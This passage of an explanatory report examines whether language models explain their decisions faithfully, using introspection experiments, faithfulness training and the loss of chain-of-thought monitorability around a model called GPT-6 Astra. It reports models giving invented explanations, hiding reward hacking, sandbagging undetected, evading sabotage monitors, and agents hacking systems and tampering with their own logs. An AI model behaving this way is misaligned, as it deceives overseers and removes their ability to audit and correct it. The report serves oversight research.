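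A chain of thought may also be incomplete without being unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava made this objection to hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and supported it with experiments on small models. They took chains of thought that had failed to mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. The written reasoning had therefore helped produce those answers, even though it left out the hint.

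The researchers also sampled many responses to each question to see whether a model that omitted the hint once would mention it on another try. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 tries in close to 90 percent of cases, while two other models stayed below 50 percent. Extra tries hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option. Repeated sampling is useful to a researcher who can run a model 16 times, but not to a loan applicant, who gets one explanation and can't tell what it omits.

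Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message. But a model working as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks, also reads emails, notes and browsing histories, any of which might influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one question, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the models also saw evidence of someone's political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as an email chain, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool.

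Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than most. When an answer followed the person's views, they checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it, since a chain of thought can mention someone's politics without stating that they affected the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the evidence came from a tool. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the person's views from raw material. The models were therefore less open about influences that are harder for an outsider to spot. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

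In all of these experiments the hidden influence came from outside the chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted it into the model's own reasoning. They asked three models to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, a list that nearly always includes Einstein, and added an instruction to leave him out. The stated reason was either outrageous (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or fairly mild (pseudoscientists had misused his name). Across 50 questions of this type, the models left out the expected item in 56 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model and the reason.

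The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models admitted the outrageous reason in only 1 to 18 percent of replies, and the mild one in 14 to 71 percent. In one reply, the model claimed it had left Einstein out because he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, which may explain why the models rarely repeated the outrageous reason, but not why they so often left out the mild one. The reasoning before the answer did shape it, but the explanation afterwards was often invented.

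A bank or hospital can't easily find out how a particular model performs on tests like these. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its main safety reports.

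### Noticing an inserted thought

The tests so far compare what a model says about itself with how it behaves, so they can't show how it arrived at a correct description. It may have access to its own internal states, which would be introspection, or it may have made a good guess from information anyone could see.

It is easy to mistake a model's guess based on its own text for knowledge of its internal state. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and in one experiment a model appeared to know its own temperature. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence reported a high temperature at almost any setting. A different model that read only the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

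Anthropic's Jack Lindsey devised a way to rule out such guesses, called concept injection, which changes a model's activations but not the text (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). He recorded Claude's activations as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a comparison text. The difference was a pattern of numbers that represented "all caps". He added this pattern to Claude's activations in a new conversation, told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it noticed one.

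Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that the experiment could confirm only the detection and the name of the concept. Claude also said that the thought felt "overly intense", but it may have made that up.

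Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When the odd reply came up, Claude called it an accident. He then repeated the experiment but also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations just before the word appeared, and this time Claude accepted the word as intentional. So Claude's account of what it had meant to say depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But the account was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. Access to internal states doesn't guarantee a true explanation if someone has tampered with them.

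In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues ran the injection test on open-weight models. With the standard prompt, Gemma 3 27B noticed only some of the injections but never reported one that hadn't happened. Before the later stages of its training, the model had reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. Training may also suppress the ability, since it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers disabled a pattern of activity linked to refusals, detection rose from 11 to 64 percent and false alarms from zero to 7 percent.

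### What the injection tests prove

Experiments like these persuaded many people that models can introspect to some degree. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this conclusion was premature because simpler explanations fit the results.

Singh and colleagues' first alternative explanation is that models rely on cues in the input. Other researchers had derived labels from a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples and found that it could predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, and these did at least as well as the models. When the team changed the labels so that nothing in the text corresponded to them, one model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common answer.

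Input cues can't explain Lindsey's results, because his text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models were detecting anomalies in general. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer couldn't show which of the two the model had detected. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even though they had been instructed to distinguish prompts from injections. Whether Claude would make the same mistake is unknown, because outsiders can't alter its activations.

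Singh and colleagues also think that showing real introspection would take evidence about how the network produces its reports, as well as evidence that the reports are correct. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. It could be right every time without representing its own states in any meaningful sense.

Several groups published such evidence in the autumn of 2026. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three small models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to answer with a single label, so they couldn't pick up clues from their own writing. They named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. They were less reliable when no concept was injected. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly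 reported an injection in more than a third of those trials.

Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group affected whether the models reported any change, and the other helped determine which position they named. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word's position.

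This doesn't quite answer Singh and colleagues. Zou and colleagues say they don't regard anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, they argue, noticing a change in one's own processing counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't simply put the change into words. Zou and colleagues have a good case on that definition. But detecting that something unusual happened in the network does little for a refused borrower, who needs to know what the model relied on.

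Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that finding an injection may also be easier than it sounds. They altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine, with an injection four times as strong as the typical activation. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier reading its activations could identify the altered sentence 98 percent of the time, although the model did no better than chance. The classifier beat chance even on an untrained network. By the time the developers released the base version, the model could identify the sentence 90 percent of the time. But a strong injection leaves such an obvious trace that finding it is weak evidence that a model could report the subtler causes of an ordinary decision.

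Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something much more like a reason. They trained a model to choose products for invented characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who was shopping for a washing machine and gave fixed weights to five features, such as price and noise. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each feature mattered and compared its answer with the weights implied by its own choices.

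Early in training, the model already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the character's true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. But its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on choices alone, the correlation between descriptions and choices rose to 0.83. The model learned to make good decisions before it could accurately describe how it made them, so good decisions are no evidence that a model can explain them.

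Atkinson and colleagues then examined 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how truthfully they described their choices. They measured how much each model used the same parts of its network to choose and to describe its choices. The average overlap was 0.34 in the truthful models and 0.08 in the others. If this result holds more widely, an auditor could judge whether to trust a self-explanation without already knowing the right one. So far the result applies only to specially trained models whose choices follow a simple weighted sum, and a bank's language model may work very differently.

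### Training models to explain themselves

Atkinson and colleagues got truthful descriptions without training for them. Other researchers have tried to teach models to explain themselves, but they have no set of correct explanations to train on. The right explanation depends on what a particular model did, which nobody knows in advance.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, estimated by experiment which word mattered most to a model's answer. They hid each word of a sentence in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. If the model had classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, the word that lowered its confidence most when hidden might be "hate". They then trained the model to name that word when asked which word mattered most. To test this, they hid whichever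 word the model named and checked whether its answer changed.

On a task about the sentiment of short texts, the larger of their two models passed this test 14 percent of the time before training and 26 percent afterwards. The researchers' own answer key passed only about 30 percent of the time, because hiding a single word often doesn't change the answer. The training also improved other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting a sentence so that the answer would change, and there were signs of improvement on tasks it hadn't covered.

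Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models directly for disclosing what had influenced them. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model says instead that Jordan wanted to take the credit, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. During training, the model was rewarded for mentioning an added word that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that hadn't, so it would have gained nothing by mentioning everything.

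Before training, there was almost no correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned. After training, the correlation was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. When the addition was an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer was A, it was 0.66 and 0.61. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because Cheah and colleagues used the models' decisions before training to determine which additions mattered, and those decisions may have changed during training.

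The improvement carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. After training on added words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 when the influence was someone's opinion. Training on opinions didn't help Llama with added words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues also found that a model can learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. They trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision, and these copies became much better at answering correctly. But when explaining a decision in their own words, they still tended to give generic reasons or deny that the word had mattered.

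Training can improve performance on injection tests as well. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to report injected concepts and correctly named "volcano", a concept it had not been trained on. Singh and colleagues excluded such models from their study, reasoning that this kind of training might give a model a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability.

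Training for faithfulness raises a similar doubt. Some measures of faithfulness change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others remove a reasoning step from what the model has learned. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, and warns that training for one measure may not improve results on others. A bank could therefore train its model to disclose that a loan officer's opinion had swayed it, and still not know whether the model would disclose the effect of a sentence about religion.

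## Do explanations get better or worse as models become more capable?

Cheah and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the leading models are far larger. The evidence is mixed on whether size alone makes explanations more faithful. If it did, a bank could skip the special training and wait for a better model. As small models grew, the explanations they gave on request became more faithful, but the improvement seems to have levelled off. The most capable models have also begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less of a record to check an explanation against.

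### Explanations given on request

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from counterfactuals, in which a model shows how an input would have to change for it to give a different answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each model then edited the review as little as possible so that it would give the opposite label, and the researchers fed the edited version back to it. If the label flipped, the model had found a change that reversed its decision. The models did the same for a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

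The models came from two families and ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that flipped the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, after allowing for differences in task, family and prompt. Larger models were also more likely to change the passages that people had marked as the evidence for the original label.

A gain of 12 percentage points per doubling of parameters cannot continue indefinitely. Going from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters takes six doublings, which would add 72 points. A model family that started at 25 percent would reach 97 percent, and one more doubling would take it past 100.

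Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's next answer. Scores rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models and trended upward among the Gemma 3 models. The proprietary models, which are generally more capable, showed no clear trend, suggesting that the improvement stops at some point. Getting models to reason harder before answering made little difference. The share of explanations that misled all five predictors followed a similar pattern.

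| Family | Lighter model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

The rate halved in the two open-weight families, where the lighter models are tiny. It fell only modestly for Claude and hardly at all for GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the lighter Gemini model. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models give poor explanations, but that size stops mattering much past a modest level of capability. Of three earlier studies they cite, one found that faithfulness rose with size, one found that it fell and one had mixed results.

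The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues mostly tested models in the range where Mayne and colleagues also saw improvement. The two tests also measure slightly different things. In the test used by Kalyvas and colleagues, a very small model may fail just because it edits clumsily, while a competent one can pass by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", which would flip almost any model's label and takes no special self-knowledge. The prediction test measures only how much an explanation improves an observer's own guess, and most of that improvement comes from general knowledge that outside models share. Once a model has enough general knowledge, gaining more may not help, and it would need to know more about itself to improve further.

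Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they told models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched people's own evidence more closely, but flipped the label less often. A regulator who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

Better scores can also mislead because many older tests are designed to catch explanations that cover up a mistake, or to trick the model with a misleading prompt. Strong models make fewer mistakes and fall for fewer tricks, so, as Mayne and colleagues point out, these tests gradually stop catching anything. A rising score may then show only that the model has become harder to fool.

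### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Someone who wants to know what a model is doing can ask it or read what it wrote while it worked. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. For AI agents, the observer is typically another language model, which reviews the agent's actions and the text the agent uses to plan them.

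In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, explained in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why monitoring chains of thought might work better than the usual doubts suggest. Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing numbers up through a stack of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another. To go further, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom layer.

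This limit matters for safety because a system would probably need long and careful planning to do serious harm, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed. Long planning requires working memory to store intermediate results. A transformer's working memory for long chains of reasoning is the text it writes, so a monitor that reads the text has a chance of seeing the plan.

OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching their actions and outputs alone. Such reasoning also proved useful to investigators in 2026, after AI agents hacked OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate, said his team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and,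 even with them, had trouble understanding so many agents.

However capable models become, the argument is much stronger for an agent planning a break-in than for a model refusing a loan, because it applies to long reasoning and many decisions about people don't need any. A model may be able to estimate a 22 percent risk of default before it writes anything, so what it writes need not mention that a sentence about religion changed the estimate.

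It also doesn't guarantee an explanation, since an agent may have to write down its calculations but not what they are for. The guarantee depends on how much a model can work out without writing. If a model can work out internally what its predecessor had to write down, the monitor has less to read, even though neither model has tried to hide anything.

### How much models can do without writing

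Researchers use a time horizon to describe what a model can do without written reasoning. They record how long people need for each task in a collection, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The study *Think Fast* put this horizon at 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

In September 2026 the same researchers ran most of their tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, independently estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. But AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

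The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it starts to fail. The raw results gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the sets that Astra had mastered, they got 9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, ranging from under a minute to about an hour. These estimates are for tasks that a model would get right only half the time. For tasks that Astra would get right 80 percent of the time, the estimate with the imaginary tasks was a minute and a half.

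Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent of the competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent and Astra scored 55 percent. Other puzzles still seem to require written reasoning. Astra solved only 31 percent of the sudokus, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Where the ability comes from

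OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). The study examined pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text; the model's architecture; reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks; and training on text that other models generated. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can shape its chain of thought when instructed to, called controllability.

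Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and model-generated text could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem silently, and it may never control its reasoning unprompted even if it can do so on request. The proxies measure what a model could conceal, but a bank or a safety team needs to know what a monitor would miss. They are better evidence of the trend's direction than of how far it has gone.

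The pretraining result is especially awkward because nobody wants worse pretraining. Developers track pretraining quality with a measure called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence from several sources that lower perplexity reliably goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. A correlation between two things that both improve over time is weak evidence of causation by itself, but this one agrees with OpenAI's study, and the mechanism makes sense, because a model that predicts text better has to work out more before it writes each word.

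OpenAI's perplexity figures may explain why this became urgent only in 2026. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They had improved enormously by GPT-6.2, and improved again with the next internal model. If the figures are right, most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason in text. Korbak and colleagues wrote their paper during that period, when models were getting better largely by writing more. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little suitable text to test on.

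The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to judge because it seems to have changed direction. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring, but for Astra its researchers found that control increased during reinforcement learning. Earlier work had observed that the first stages of such training can make reasoning more monitorable without anyone aiming for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this happens with some training data and not with others, and that diverse data matters a great deal. The effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability therefore varies, which leaves developers some room to influence it.

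### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and much better at controlling what it wrote there. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card.

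OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to evade its monitors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that internal monitors missed. So models can sometimes withhold their reasoning, at least when told to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In one test, Astra had to solve mathematics problems while working on something else, and a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics noticed every time. This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues, since the problems were hard enough that Astra had to write out its reasoning, although a real monitor wouldn't know so precisely what to look for.

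At the same time, Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. One test, which OpenAI built after studying the Hugging Face incident, checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

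The two findings are hard to interpret together. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times. If a monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's because Astra reveals less, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. The real distortion is probably much smaller than in this example, because OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. The drop from 48 percent to zero is stronger evidence, because checking whether a model went beyond its target doesn't require reading its reasoning. But Astra may have recognised some tests as tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

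A dispute about Astra's design had begun just before the release. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth, which runs the same text through the network's layers more than once before the model writes anything. If the number of layers limits how far a model can reason silently, repeating them has the effect of adding more. Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought Astra used only a limited amount of it, but feared that developers would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations.

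Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, then said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company had limited what outsiders could see of the model's outputs to improve its capabilities.

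A few days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki attributed the fall in monitorability to three changes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and because developers have to supervise those messages, the boundary around the private reasoning blurs. Second, models are better at thinking about and managing their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them much smarter before they write anything. Korbak, by then also at OpenAI, found that models' control over their chain of thought and their ability to work without one had both increased across several generations.

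*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains the whole decline in monitorability, which was larger than the earlier trend predicted. OpenAI's March study had also suggested that more reinforcement learning would reduce control. But the commentary adds that everyone, including OpenAI, should hope the company is wrong to blame capability. A developer can reverse a bad choice of architecture or a mistake in training, but if the cause is intelligence itself, every developer that builds a better model will have the same problem. OpenAI's November study suggests that both explanations are partly right, because better pretraining and some architectural changes each increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

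Nothing published since suggests that Astra was an exception. If the link with pretraining holds, the perplexity figures for GPT-6.2 and its unreleased successor suggest still more silent reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes from the institute's own pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Training models to show more of their reasoning

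Having a monitor read the chain of thought during training and penalise anything suspicious is dangerous, because the model can learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Researchers checked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developer didn't intend. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by about a quarter, but words associated with hacking became much rarer, so anyone judging the model by its words would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning,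 the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that avoids this trap. It adds a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, with no monitor to please and no labels marking good or bad reasoning. They measure informativeness with a quantity called mutual information:

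I(R; O) = H(O) − H(O | R)

H(O) is an observer's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning R, and H(O | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications, so the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the decision correctly 90 percent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, about 0.47 bits remain. The reasoning has therefore supplied about 0.53 bits of information, whereas reasoning that would fit either decision equally well would supply none.

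Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors first tried this on three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to get past a monitor, and one had changed after training on artificial documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

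These results are encouraging, but the method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and such reasoning may still omit the cause. "This applicant's debts are too high, so I'll refuse" predicts a refusal perfectly, even if the model would have approved an application with the same debts and no sentence about religion. The method seems more useful for detecting that an agent is about to do something harmful than for telling a refused applicant the reason. It would help the applicant only if the reward also depended on how well the reasoning predicts changes in the decision in other cases, which is closer to what Cheah and colleagues trained for.

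*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways of training models for monitorability, using models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, one language model judges the reasoning during training and three different ones serve as monitors in the final test. This is a sensible precaution, because a model could learn to satisfy only the judge it was trained with. The harder test will be applying these methods to a model that can do most of a task before it starts writing. Training can encourage such a model to write more, but the extra text might just be a tidy account of a conclusion it had already reached.

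Another approach is to monitor a model's activations instead of its chain of thought, which OpenAI lists among the alternatives it is investigating. In one form, a second model turns activations into sentences, so that people can read what a network is representing even when it writes nothing. This could reveal some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but the sentences are themselves explanations produced by a language model, and they may also be unfaithful, because the second model may fill gaps with whatever is plausible in the context. Researchers can test the second model where they know the answer, for instance by injecting a concept, as Lindsey did, and checking whether it appears in the output, but they have no known answer to compare with for an ordinary loan decision.

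### How much the loss matters

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report by AISI, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities about how well people can oversee AI systems and how that might change. The report separates three jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The disagreements over Astra are easier to understand when divided the same way, because written reasoning matters more for some of these jobs than for others.

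Monitoring during use has the best backup, because monitors can still see destructive actions when the reasoning is hidden. Korbak said that the monitors OpenAI uses, which see both reasoning and actions, still work reliably on Astra. Audits depend more on the reasoning, because a model that deliberately does badly on a test takes no suspicious action. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. Investigations may suffer most. Greenblatt noted that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tampered with records of their own activity. He argued that with more silent reasoning, agents could build an elaborate false account that investigators would struggle to see through.

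Experts also disagree about how quickly things will get worse. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", but the company's safety plans still depend on it. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the monitoring will very probably no longer be good enough for what OpenAI now uses it for. The researcher xuan thought people had overreacted to the reports about recurrent depth, because a few extra passes have much the same effect as a few extra layers. Readers of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* disagreed about what its numbers imply. One argued that even a few minutes of private thought is enough to consider escaping and to look for harmless-seeming first steps. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour isn't enough to plan a whole escape past good monitors, but doubted that companies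 would be competent enough to have them.

The optimists' best argument is that developers have an incentive to keep their models monitorable. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because the same small flaw in behaviour is more dangerous in a more capable model. He argues that nobody should want an extremely capable model that can do severe harm undetected. OpenAI has said that it won't let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but it doesn't specify the limit in its system card.

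Carroll's argument is persuasive for disasters, which a developer would have to answer for, but weaker for a bank's loan model. If the model predicts defaults accurately but doesn't write out how, the bank loses little, and the applicant has only the explanation the model gives when asked.

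## Can people follow an explanation from a system that surpasses them?

Suppose a future bank model refused a loan and gave the applicant a complete and accurate explanation. The applicant might still not understand the decision, because the true reasons could be too complicated for anyone to follow.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will inevitably make some decisions that can't be explained in a way that is both accurate and understandable. The paper's example is a mortgage system that feeds 100 facts about each applicant into a neural network. The system could report all 100 facts and every weight in the network, but that would just be a copy of the model, and nobody would learn anything from it. If it named only the two facts that mattered most, applicants would understand the explanation, but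 it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy concludes that explanations become less accurate as they become easier to understand.

Explanations become harder for people to follow as systems become more capable. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine can work with billions. When a small child asks where babies come from, parents simplify or mention a stork. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent system to have even more trouble explaining some of its decisions to the smartest adult.

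Yampolskiy also makes a more formal argument that treats explanation as a kind of compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This is true, but it proves only that some strings can't be compressed, not that a particular loan refusal can't be. The argument also doesn't show how much of the model is relevant to a decision.

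Another of the paper's arguments relies on Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions are like statements and explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. This argument is weaker, because any decision a system has made came from a finite computation. A complete account of the decision therefore exists, and the obstacle to following it is still its length.

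According to a 2018 essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, if people could follow a full explanation of what an AI system does, that explanation would be a simpler version of the system, and nobody would need the original.

Schwartz (2022), a physicist at Harvard, starts from much the same premise in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* but is more cheerful about it. He describes neural networks that identify top quarks, unstable particles that physicists recognise by what they decay into. The networks do significantly better than methods based on physicists' own knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements that account for part of this success, but the networks always outperform those measurements, and Schwartz expects the gap to grow.

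Other physicists had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to explain it to a person, much as a good scientist can explain an idea to a child. Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on an evolutionary timescale. In Schwartz's view, nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, so people shouldn't expect machines to be able to explain things to them. People can instead admire the results, as they admire athletes. This attitude suits a physicist, who can test the network on simulated particles and see that it works, but it is less useful to someone who has been refused a loan and has to decide what to do next.

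### What an explanation can leave out

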